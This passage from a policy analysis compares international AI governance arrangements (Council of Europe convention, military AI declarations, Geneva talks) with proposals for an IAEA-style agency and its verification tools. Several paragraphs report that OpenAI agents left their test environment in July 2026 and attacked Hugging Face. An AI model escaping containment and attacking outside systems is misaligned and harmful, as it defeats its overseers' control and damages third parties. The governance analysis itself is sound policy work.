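A state that joins must "adopt or maintain" measures to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The measures must serve general principles, including transparency, accountability, equality and privacy. Someone whose rights an AI system has seriously affected must be able to complain to an authority and to get enough information to contest the decision.

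The Council of Europe (2024) treaty also requires parties to have a way to identify, assess and reduce the risks of AI throughout a system's life, including testing before first use "where appropriate".

The treaty requires governments to "adopt or maintain" measures that give effect to it. According to its explanatory report (Council of Europe, 2024), a government can comply by keeping laws it already has, and guidance without legal force can also count as a measure. The report is not an authoritative interpretation, but it records the drafters' intentions, which did not include creating new human rights. A country with good courts, a data protection authority and equality laws might have to change very little.

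### The choice on private companies

The treaty applies in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them, such as a contractor that sorts visa applications. For all other companies, each party must "address risks and impacts", either by applying the treaty's principles and obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures", which may be voluntary. Each party must declare its choice and may change it at any time.

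The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows how three signatories have used this option. Norway will apply the principles and obligations to private companies. Ukraine will take other measures but does not specify them. The EU will apply the principles and obligations to companies through its AI Act, which those companies must obey regardless of the treaty.

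Private companies develop nearly all frontier models, so this choice largely determines what the treaty could do about those models. If the United States ratified the treaty, it could declare that it relies on other measures and cite developers' voluntary testing agreements with CAISI. SecurityWeek's *The AI Convention* called the treaty's intent laudable but said the usual exemptions needed to satisfy many nations weakened it.

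### Security, defence and research

A party does not have to apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security, although these must still respect international law. The treaty does not cover national defence, because the Council of Europe's founding Statute excludes it from the organisation's work. It also does not cover research on systems that are not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

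The security exemption depends on what a government uses an AI system for, not on the system itself. If the police use a face-recognition program to find a burglar, the treaty applies. If an intelligence service uses the same program to find a foreign spy, the government may choose not to apply the treaty. If an army uses the program to choose targets, the treaty does not apply.

### A dangerous frontier model as an example

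Suppose a company in a country bound by the treaty has trained a model that can break into well-protected computer networks without human help.

| Situation | What the government must do | What it remains free to do |
|---|---|---|
| The company is still testing the model internally. | Nothing, unless the tests could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. | Leave the company alone. |
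| The company wants to sell access to the model. | Have measures to assess and reduce the risks, with testing where appropriate. | Allow the release without examining the model itself. |
| A welfare office uses the model to help decide on benefits. | Apply the treaty in full and give claimants a way to contest decisions. | Keep using the model. |
| An intelligence service uses it against a foreign state. | Respect international law. | Not apply the treaty. |
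| The army uses it. | Nothing under this treaty. | Set its own rules, within the laws of war. |

The exception for risky tests might matter more than the drafters expected. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face. The treaty leaves open whether it covers such a test. One government could argue that it does, because the test threatens the privacy of people whose data the victim holds, while another could treat the attack as an ordinary computer crime.

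A party must also "assess the need for a moratorium or ban" on uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law, but it can choose a milder response. The government in the example could have considered a ban, rejected it, let the company release the model and still complied. The treaty has no threshold of capability or compute that would have required a different decision.

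The treaty therefore does more for welfare claimants than for potential victims of a cyber-attack. This is reasonable for a human rights treaty, and AI will affect many more people through benefits decisions than through a catastrophe. But the treaty does little about the dangers that governments discussed at Bletchley.

### Reports and conferences

Each party must report to a conference of the parties, made up of the governments themselves, within two years of joining and periodically after that. The conference has no fixed timetable, and its recommendations are not binding. Two parties that disagree about the treaty must seek a settlement by negotiation or other peaceful means, but neither can take the other to court without its consent.

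The treaty is stricter about domestic oversight. Each party must have at least one independent body to oversee compliance, with the powers, expertise and money it needs. Such a regulator could examine a company's documents, which nobody can demand under the Hiroshima code. It would do less to reassure a foreign government, because that government would have to rely on an authority the other state had chosen. The explanatory report even allows the body to be part of a government department, provided it works independently enough.

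### One ratification in two years

In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database listed 20 states and the EU as signatories to the treaty. Only the EU had ratified it. It did so on 15 May 2026 at a ministers' meeting in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026).

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. The EU's ratification counts towards the five but not the three, because the EU is not a member state, so four more were needed, including three from member states. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, which begins with the fifth ratification. Even if four states had ratified in the last week of October 2026, it could not have entered into force before 1 February 2027.

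The EU's 27 countries are not listed separately. Of the Council of Europe's other 19 members, 15 have signed, including Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine. The remaining signatories are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay. The Biden administration signed for the United States on the first day, but ratification seems very unlikely under Trump, who opposes international regulation of AI.

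China took no part in the drafting, and neither did Russia, which the Council of Europe expelled in 2022. Either can join only after the treaty comes into force, and only if every party agrees to invite it.

### The declaration on military AI

After presenting its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, the United States revised the text with other governments and relaunched it in November. The November version has ten measures. Governments that endorse it should, among other things:

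- review whether their military AI complies with international law
- have senior officials oversee the uses with the gravest consequences
- reduce unintended bias
- train users to understand a system's limits and not trust it too readily
- give each system a well-defined purpose and test it throughout its life
- be able to detect unintended behaviour and switch the system off

For a drone that recognises military vehicles, this means testing the software on the kinds of vehicle it will encounter and teaching operators which mistakes it makes. If the drone began to mark ambulances as targets, the army should be able to notice and withdraw it. However, the declaration does not specify how many mistakes are acceptable, ban any weapon, or require a person to approve each attack.

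The first version had also called on states to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version omitted this. The omission perhaps mattered little to most of the countries that endorsed the new text, since they have no nuclear weapons, but for the United States, Britain and France it would have been one of the most important promises in the document.

About 30 countries had endorsed the declaration when Vice President Kamala Harris announced the new version on 1 November 2023, and 58 had by late November 2024. They included most NATO members, Japan, South Korea and Singapore, but not China, Russia or India. The endorsing states first met in March 2024 to compare their practices. They do not inspect one another and are not required to publish reports.

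The declaration probably changed little in the United States, since it resembles a directive on autonomous weapons that the Pentagon had updated three weeks before the declaration's first version. American officers have to follow the directive because it is an order. A country without such rules could use the declaration as a template for its own, which would bind its soldiers without a treaty.

### From The Hague to A Coruña

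The REAIM conferences on military AI are open to a wider group of countries than the one endorsing the American declaration, and each conference has produced its own non-binding text.

| Conference | Countries that endorsed the text | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Between 57 and just over 60, depending on the count | Yes | Yes |
| Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
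| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | 35 of the 85 present | No | No |

The Spanish text was no more binding than its predecessors, but it was more concrete, which may have put some governments off. Politics had also changed. The Trump administration had already refused to sign another non-binding text at the Paris AI summit a year earlier. The United States and China, whose military AI worries other countries most, had both endorsed the modest call of 2023 but declined to sign its successor three years later.

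### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have reached two understandings on human control. In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The White House said this in a written statement, and an official Chinese summary echoed it, according to Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes*. It was the first such commitment the two governments had made together. They did not say how either government would show that it was keeping the commitment.

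In September 2026 Trump and Xi agreed on the channel for AI incidents. CBS News reported that, according to the Chinese foreign ministry, they also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between the two armed forces. This could help calm a crisis after a machine makes a mistake, but it would not limit what either side lets its machines do.

The second understanding came from the Shenzhen meeting of 19 November 2026 and covers more than nuclear weapons. No written statement included it, so the main evidence for it is what Treasury Secretary Bessent told CNBC the next day. The Czech Centrum.cz report *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry wrote of keeping AI under human control but mentioned no specific limits on military systems.

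Bessent described the agreement in two ways. According to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, he first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then that "no major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks out and destroys a single truck on its own would break the first rule but probably not the second.

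It is also unclear whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike, as Centrum.cz points out. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* observed that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Monitoring would be difficult even if both governments were willing. An inspector can count missiles, but a software change could let a drone that needed an operator's approval one day attack without it the next.

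Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, supports the aim of human control. But he told VOA that unless governments define which decisions must stay with humans, commanders under pressure may come to rely on the machine's recommendations, leaving humans involved in every decision without really making it.

### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

For more than ten years, governments have met in Geneva under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a new rule.

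The Seventh Review Conference ended early on 21 November 2026 after five days of talks. Seven countries, with Brazil and Austria among the leaders, had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument. About 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposal, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*.

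Some delegations would not accept a mandate to "negotiate" an instrument, so the conference compromised and agreed to "develop" one, as Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reported. A group of government experts has two years to write it and to recommend whether it should be binding. They will try to determine which weapons the laws of war already allow states to prohibit and which need only regulation.

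Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN disarmament chief, called the conference's result a "significant achievement" and said a binding treaty was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The campaign group Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down". Ziegler (2026) judged in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that the conference had produced very little agreement. The conference clearly failed to meet Guterres's goal of a finished treaty by the end of 2026, but it went a step beyond the 2023 mandate, which had asked the experts only to formulate elements of an instrument.

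The International Committee of the Red Cross wants states to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. It points out that 163 states had called for negotiations in a UN committee a month earlier. Those states could write a treaty elsewhere without waiting for consensus, as others did in 1997 for anti-personnel landmines. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine treaty, and an autonomous weapons treaty without them would leave out some of the armies most likely to use such weapons.

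### Whether binding form brings stronger control

A government would have more specific work to do under the American declaration than under the Council of Europe convention if it took both texts equally seriously, even though only the convention is binding. The declaration calls for rigorous testing of military AI over its whole life, while the convention requires testing only where appropriate.

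A binding treaty does have advantages. A party to the convention would have to report on its measures and keep an oversight body, and a new government would inherit these duties. To leave, a party would have to give formal notice and wait at least three months. The United States endorsed the REAIM texts of 2023 and 2024 but could simply decline the 2026 text. However, the convention's duties do not bind a government that, like the United States, has signed it but not ratified it.

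The NPT also allows a party to leave on three months' notice, but it controls more than the Council of Europe's convention because its parties must accept inspectors, who count a specific material. Inspectors need a legal right to enter, and only a binding agreement can oblige a reluctant state to grant it. The convention is binding but creates no such right, so it does not let outsiders check a government.

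Governments choose an agreement's form and content together, so this comparison is not a fair test of treaties in general. They could accept a binding text in Strasbourg partly because its duties were loose and it did not cover their armies. In Geneva, where a treaty might have taken weapons away from them, the United States and Russia refused even to commit to negotiating one. It is also too early to judge the convention, because no party has yet had to file a report.

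The AI convention could still become stricter. The ozone treaty of 1985 set no limits on harmful chemicals, but governments added limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. The AI convention's preamble likewise allows for further instruments on specific issues. An instrument on frontier models would bind only the states that ratified it, and it still could not cover defence, which the Council of Europe's Statute excludes.

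### The treaty and the declaration on the six design features

| Design feature | Council of Europe convention | Political Declaration on military AI |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | 20 states and the EU had signed by October 2026, but only the EU had ratified. | 58 countries by late November 2024, without China, Russia or India. |
| Legal force | Binding on its parties once it comes into force, which had not happened by December 2026. | None. |
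| Object covered | AI that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Defence is excluded, and national security is optional. | Military AI, including weapons. |
| Checking | National oversight bodies, and reports that parties submit to one another. | Each state audits its own armed forces. |
| Consequences of a breach | Negotiation between the parties and non-binding recommendations. | Embarrassment at most. |
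| Revision | An amendment needs the acceptance of every party. Willing parties can add a separate protocol. | Governments can agree on a new version without ratification, as they did in 2023. |

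## Proposals for an AI agency with inspectors

None of the AI agreements reached since 2023 gives international inspectors the right to enter a laboratory or a data centre. Researchers began designing a body with that right in the summer of 2023, soon after OpenAI and Guterres spoke in favour of one. In September 2026 the leaders of 20 countries asked UN members to explore an institution that could "enable verification" of frontier AI. The designs differ mainly over whom to inspect. Under some, inspectors would enter data centres, while under others the body would only check whether each government supervises its own companies.

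### Four jobs for an international body

In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Lewis Ho and colleagues separated four jobs that people tend to combine when they call for a global AI body. A commission would assess the science of AI, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change does for climate. A governance organisation would set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps monitor compliance. A third body would spread access to the technology, and a fourth would bring researchers together to work on safety, as CERN does for physics.

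By 2026 governments had started on the first job with the UN panel and the International AI Safety Report, and China's WAICO had taken on part of the third. Nobody had created an organisation to set and monitor standards, the only one of the four that would need inspectors.

### Certifying countries instead of companies

Robert Trager and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, proposed an international organisation that would inspect governments. It would set minimum standards for civilian AI and certify each country whose regulator enforced them. Certified countries would refuse to import goods made with uncertified countries' AI, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. The plan leaves out military AI.

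The proposal borrows from two existing bodies. One is the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. National authorities, not ICAO, license airlines and aircraft, and ICAO's auditors check whether each authority has adequate laws, staff and inspections. ICAO's members can ban flights, though ICAO itself cannot. The US Federal Aviation Administration assesses other countries' oversight against ICAO standards, and airlines from a country that fails cannot add flights to the United States.

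The other model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to fight money laundering. Its standards are not a treaty and have no legal force, but ignoring them can be expensive. Experts from other countries review each member, and the task force publishes a "grey list" of countries with weak controls, which makes foreign banks more careful about dealing with them. In a 2021 IMF working paper, Kida and Paetzold estimated that a grey listing reduces the flow of foreign capital into a country by 7.6% of GDP on average.

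Certification would spare companies from showing their models to foreigners, and it would need far fewer inspectors than the IAEA has. But an auditor who checks laws and staffing might approve a regulator that never uses its powers. The trade penalty would also be hard to apply. Customs officers cannot tell whether an engineer designed a car with help from an uncertified country's chatbot, and few governments would ban American software if the United States stayed out.

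Regroup Playbook's *Look to the Skies* also argues for aviation over the nuclear model, because governments closely guarded nuclear technology from the start, while AI, like flying, is already part of daily life. Aviation's rules have lasted from propeller planes to jets that can land themselves. However, aviation regulators learned much of what they know from crashes that everybody could see. Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?* points out that the 2026 AI incidents at Hugging Face and in Australia happened during tests, before the systems reached customers. An AI counterpart to ICAO would therefore have to cover testing before release as well.

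### An agency backed by a chips treaty

Belfield (2024) proposes the fullest design based on nuclear institutions, in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. Each government would first regulate its own developers. A company would notify the regulator before a very large training run, explain how it protects the model's weights, report on its largest data centres and share its safety tests. In time the regulator could refuse permission to train or release a model.

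An International AI Agency would harmonize and monitor these national systems. Like the IAEA, it would also promote research and share the benefits. A "Secure Chips Agreement", Belfield's counterpart to the NPT, would penalize countries without a certified system by barring them from importing the most advanced chips.

Belfield argues that chips are easier to control than nuclear goods because fewer companies make them. Each type of sensitive equipment on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. He also expects only five to ten companies to be able to afford frontier training. If past growth continued, a training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips and 5 gigawatts of power, which would be difficult to hide.

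The agency would grow in five phases:

1. State institutes test frontier models.
2. The institutes form an international network.
3. Governments agree on safeguards at the AI summits.
4. The agency begins to monitor compliance.
5. Inspectors try out audits of data centres.

The first two phases have taken place. The third was supposed to happen at the summits, but governments dropped their plan for common risk thresholds after the Seoul summit. The American rules that Belfield wanted to build on are also gone. In January 2025, President Trump revoked the executive order that required developers to report large training runs. Belfield thought the whole process might take decades.

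Governments have begun to organise the chip supply chain for another purpose, to protect sensitive technology and depend less on suppliers they do not trust. On 15 November 2026 the United States and nine partners, including Japan, South Korea, India and Britain, signed the San Francisco Declaration, according to Anews' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026). Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission were expected to follow. A chips treaty would need many of the same countries, above all the Netherlands, where ASML builds the only machines that can print the most advanced chips. But the Anews article mentions no condition tying a country's access to chips to its safety rules.

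### The Norway–Finland call

Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, brought the idea of an agency back into diplomacy on 21 September 2026. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 signatories from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and the Commission is not a state, so the Romanian site DCNews's count of 22 states is too high.

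The countries include Australia, Canada, Germany, Singapore, Spain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Kazakhstan, Kenya and South Africa signed too, although they had joined China's WAICO two months earlier. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among them at the launch. By late autumn, more than 30 countries supported the call, according to Regroup Playbook.

The leaders asked companies to develop open safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give independent evaluators enough access to judge the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to expertise and trusted testing. They also asked UN members to "explore creating" an institution able to set standards, enable verification and convene states when a model crosses a capability threshold.

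The wording is cautious. A company cannot make a test mandatory for itself, so the first request requires legislation, which the leaders do not explicitly ask for. "Enable verification" could mean sending inspectors or publishing a method for national testers to use. When a model crossed the threshold, the institution would call a meeting, whereas the agency OpenAI described in 2023 could have restricted the model's deployment. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders' call is not binding and does not specify the thresholds.

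Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reported that Støre compared the institution to the IAEA. Stubb also prefers an IAEA-like body within the UN, but wants to keep other options open so that nobody rejects it just for being part of the UN, according to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*. Støre hoped the G7, and the G20 under its coming British presidency, would take up the subject because those groups are more focused.

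Others made similar proposals that month. In Time magazine's *How to Govern the Existential Risk of AI*, Robinson and Üzümcü (2026) cited nuclear weapons and infectious diseases as global risks that the world had managed to govern. Robinson is a former president of Ireland, and Üzümcü once ran the agency that inspects chemical weapons. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reported that a candidate to succeed Guterres wanted rules like those for nuclear weapons. At the General Assembly, Türkiye proposed a UN convention and Singapore a framework convention, while Britain preferred global principles. These governments want different things, so they can agree to "explore" an institution more easily than they can choose one.

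The Élysée listed the Norway–Finland call among the efforts that had prepared the ground for its own Paris Call in November. Five of the nine governments on the Dutch list of Paris signatories had supported the earlier call: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway. The General Assembly scheduled an informal meeting on responsible AI for 15 December to build support before the Global Dialogue of May 2027. Biometric Update reported that it was still undecided who would have the power to enforce any rules.

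### What inspectors could check

In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) looks for an AI counterpart to each of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate countries. She assesses how difficult each would be to build, whether it would need several governments, who would want it and how soon it could be ready. She describes three of them in detail. She takes no position on whether an AI agency should exist.

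She rates a database of public information as highly feasible. The IAEA's version searches the web twice a day for news, scientific articles and company announcements, and analysts confirm or discard what it finds. A version for AI could combine model releases, patents and shipping records for hardware. Researchers could build it without anyone's permission, but it would miss anything companies and governments kept secret.

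Voluntary reporting gets a medium rating, because developers already publish system cards and could add audits or the results of attempts to make a model misbehave. A confidential inventory of each data centre's hardware gets a low rating. The difficulty is political, because no international body can demand the inventory, although operators presumably know what they have bought.

In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) asked whether engineers could build the devices that policy researchers often take for granted. He sorted 20 mechanisms into four groups, ranging from ready to use to speculative, and found that the ones a treaty would need most are the least developed. The table combines several of his ratings with the tools that other proposals rely on.

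| What inspectors would check | How | What exists now |
|---|---|---|
| Chip stocks | A register of serial numbers, with random audits | Proposals, but no world register |
| Data centres | Power meters and infrared images | Good enough to find large sites, but not to tell what they compute |
| Large training runs | Cloud companies' billing and usage records | In daily use, but each company sees only its own customers |
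| Large training runs | Software that recognises training from power use and network traffic | Works when the operator cooperates |
| Large training runs | Meters inside the chips | No working prototype |
| Safety procedures | System cards, outside tests and visits by evaluators | In use, mostly by voluntary agreement |

The recognition software identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. Nobody has systematically tested it against an operator who disguises training as something else, as a cheating country would. Power use is also an unreliable sign of training, because a climate simulation draws a lot of electricity for weeks too. Ansari found no published study of how often power monitoring would raise a false alarm.

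A meter inside the chip would count operations directly. In one design, 10,000 small security blocks spread across the chip each check that the owner has a valid licence. They would take up less than 1% of an H100, a widely used Nvidia chip with 80 billion transistors. In another, a separate processor in a sealed case monitors everything that enters or leaves the chip. The H100 already contains performance counters, but Nvidia designed them to find faults, and owners can access them through the chip's software.

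Ansari cites one estimate that such meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years until enough chips had them. If chip companies started in January 2027, inspectors could begin relying on the meters between mid-2032 and the beginning of 2035. He argues that the meters need not be impossible to tamper with as long as tampering leaves a trace, which is also how the IAEA's seals work.

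Checking safety procedures requires people more than devices. Inspectors could read a developer's plans, interview staff and repeat some of its tests, as Britain's AISI already does by agreement. Regroup Playbook reports that some frontier laboratories have begun to give independent evaluators the same access as staff. An agency could accredit these evaluators, which would address the question of who checks their work, but it would first need a common standard for that work.

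### A hidden training run as an example

Suppose a government secretly trains a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, five times the threshold that Belfield saw emerging as a standard in 2024. Each of its chips performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly what an H100 manages at 40% of its maximum speed:

5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴) = 1.25 × 10¹² chip-seconds ≈ 14.5 million chip-days

If the world had ten million registered chips and 1% went missing, the missing 100,000 could finish the run in about 145 days. But Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, estimated in January 2026 that the world's AI chips were equivalent to more than 15 million H100s. At that size, 1% would be 150,000 chips, enough to finish the run in a little over three months.

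Losses on this scale are realistic. In a 2025 report for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. But those chips presumably went to many buyers, and a single training run needs its chips to be closely connected.

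Random audits would be good at finding gaps in a register. If 1% of the chips are missing and inspectors ask to see 300 chosen at random, the chance that all 300 are present is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so the inspectors would discover a gap about 95% of the time. A sample this small is enough because a chip is either there or not, whereas measurement errors at a large plutonium plant can hide dozens of significant quantities.

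A gap does not prove cheating, because honest operators also have chips that break or are scrapped. Inspectors would need records of every disposal, perhaps with the chip itself as proof. An audit cannot find chips that were never registered, including the millions sold before the register began.

Electricity use is a second clue. At the H100's maximum of 700 watts, 100,000 chips would draw 70 megawatts before cooling. In a day, they would use more than 450 times the electricity that went into training BLOOM, an open model from 2022. The government could divide the chips among 100 sites of 0.7 megawatts each, which would look much more like ordinary server rooms. This would make training slower and technically harder, but it would also make the recognition software less accurate.

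Better algorithms would gradually undermine all these checks. Anson Ho and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given performance halves about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At the central rate, it falls to an eighth in two years:

| | Today | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Compute for the same performance | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 6.25 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
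| Time with 100,000 chips | 145 days | 18 days |
| Chips needed to finish in 145 days | 100,000 | 12,500 |
| Share of ten million registered chips | 1% | 0.125% |
| Random checks for a 95% chance of finding the gap | about 300 | about 2,400 |

Inspectors could still carry out 2,400 checks. The legal threshold is a bigger problem, because the same dangerous model would now fall below 10²⁶ FLOP and need no permission. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an expert panel adjust the limit whenever a model reaches a known level of performance with less compute. One of its eight authors works for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development.

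Belfield, by contrast, expects the threshold to rise over time so that it affects only a few frontier systems. Both ideas are reasonable, but a rising threshold would exempt older dangerous models, while a falling one would eventually cover more companies than inspectors could handle. The panel would also learn only about methods that developers disclosed. Belfield acknowledges that major advances in algorithms or in training across many sites would make his proposals "much less motivating".

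### Objections and replies

Vadim Kozyulin of Russia's Diplomatic Academy considers an IAEA for AI unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026). The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025), a report by Chinese and foreign experts, also says that "technology control" has not effectively restricted AI's spread. Supporters of an agency reply that people can copy software but not chips, and that training a frontier model takes a great many of them.

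This reply works only until training ends, because anyone who then obtains the weights can run the model with far less hardware. An agency would therefore have to check how well developers guard their weights. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no company had reached the third of five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND. A company at that level could probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees from stealing them.

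A second objection is that private companies lead in AI, while governments built the bomb. But private companies also run nuclear power stations, under licences from governments that have accepted safeguards. The United States has shown that it can control an AI developer when it wants to. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to suspend foreigners' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not verify users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update. But governments lack the will to use such powers on behalf of an international agency.

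Critics also point out that there is no agreed line between safe and dangerous AI. The nuclear lines had to be negotiated too. The 20% enrichment level that separates low-enriched from highly enriched uranium is a convention, and under the NPT only countries that had tested a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 may keep nuclear weapons. Thresholds for AI already exist, set at 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute in the EU and 10²⁶ in the revoked US executive order. However, an AI threshold would need a revision procedure from the start, because the compute needed to reach a given capability halves about every eight months, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb does not shrink in this way.

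The objection that the most powerful states do not agree on the danger is harder to answer. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance, and China might see an American-led treaty on chips the same way. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose work is reviewed in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), argue that the NPT became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and saw a shared interest in stopping other states from getting nuclear weapons. They consider a similar AI agreement unlikely until the major powers agree on what stability would mean.

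A shock can change this. Hatz also describes research by Zaidi and Dafoe, who found that between 1944 and 1951 governments seriously considered proposals that would normally have seemed naive. The Norway–Finland call came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, which fits the pattern. But the United States and China responded to the same events only with their private warning channel.

Another objection is that inspections did not settle the dispute over Iran, partly because the Security Council was divided. The AI designs are meant to avoid this weakness by leaving the penalty to suppliers and importers, who could stop a shipment without a Council vote. A chip ban would take effect slowly, though, because the country would keep the chips it already had, and those might be enough for a government about to finish a dangerous training run.

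Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin civil rights group AlgorithmWatch, objected that negotiating a world agreement takes years while companies carry on, and that the EU and the United States could already prosecute executives or fine companies billions under existing laws, as cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* reported. He is right about the time, but a world agreement is compatible with using existing laws, because both the certification plan and Belfield's agency depend on national regulators that enforce their own laws.

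### Whether the nuclear analogy misleads

Some critics think that "an IAEA for AI" is the wrong starting point, for reasons that Hatz collects. AI has uses throughout the economy, whereas nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology. AI is also digital and hard to detect, it develops quickly and unpredictably, and private groups do much of the research.

The greatest difficulty for inspectors is that the same AI model can have both legitimate and harmful uses. Uranium enriched to 90% has few civilian uses, so an inspector who finds it has good reason for alarm. But a model that finds flaws in software helps a company repair them as much as it helps a thief exploit them. An inspector could confirm that the model exists and is powerful without learning whether anyone intends to misuse it.

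Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She concluded that the comparison is useful even where the two technologies differ, because it gives researchers precise terms for rivalry between states, provides warnings such as the failure of the Baruch Plan, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. Her selection favours this conclusion, because she left out works that discuss the analogy without examining a nuclear case in enough depth, and a critic who thought the comparison pointless would have little reason to examine one.

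Krawec's results support a more limited use of the comparison. The nuclear tool she considers easiest to copy is a database of public information, which doesn't depend on radioactivity or require an agency. Tools for counting material are harder to transfer, because an AI agency would be counting chips as a proxy for models. Politicians who promise an IAEA for AI may also lead the public to expect a body that can stop a dangerous project, which the IAEA has no power to do.

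### The proposals on the six design features

| Design feature | Certification of countries (Trager and colleagues) | Agency and chips agreement (Belfield) | Norway–Finland call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership | Countries that want to trade with certified ones. | Countries that want advanced chips. | Open to all UN members. |
| Legal force | National laws on trade and AI. | National laws and an international agreement on chips. | None. |
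| Object covered | Governments' oversight of civilian AI. | Large training runs, data centres and advanced chips. | Frontier models, with thresholds still to be set. |
| Checking | Auditors examine the national regulator. | The agency monitors national systems and later inspects data centres. | An institution would "enable verification". |
| Consequences of a breach | Loss of markets and possibly of chips. | No more imports of advanced chips. | None stated. States would meet when a model crossed a threshold. |
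| Revision | The organisation updates its standards, and countries change their laws. | The compute threshold rises with the frontier. | Not specified. |

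## How the AI arrangements differ from the nuclear one, and why

This table sets the nuclear system beside the AI arrangements that governments have made since 2023.

| Arrangement | Membership | Legal force | Object covered | Checking | Consequences of a breach | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear system | 191 NPT parties | Binding | Nuclear material, in kilograms | IAEA inspectors | Board vote, then the Security Council | Amendments almost never pass; optional additions |
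| Bletchley and later summits | 28 countries and the EU at first, then a new list each time | None | Frontier AI, later AI in general | Outsiders grade companies, nobody checks governments | Bad publicity | A new text at each summit |
| Government testing | Ten countries and the EU | None | Models that developers submit, or whose weights are public | State testers | A warning to the developer and the public | Institutes change their tests freely |
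| Hiroshima code | The G7, 66 supporting countries and regions, volunteer companies | None | "Advanced AI systems" | The OECD checks that reports are complete | Removal from a list | The G7 can rewrite it |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to 193 states | None | AI, except military uses | The panel reviews published research | None | A new resolution |
| WAICO | 37 signatories | A treaty, with no known safety duties | AI in general | None known | None known | Not known |
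| US-China channel | Two governments | None | Undefined "incidents" | None | None | By agreement |
| Council of Europe convention | 20 states and the EU signed, only the EU ratified | Binding once in force | AI that affects human rights, democracy or the rule of law | National bodies, reports between parties | Negotiation | Amendments need every party |
| Declaration on military AI | 58 countries | None | Military AI | Each state audits itself | Embarrassment | A new version by agreement |

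### Legal force and access to models

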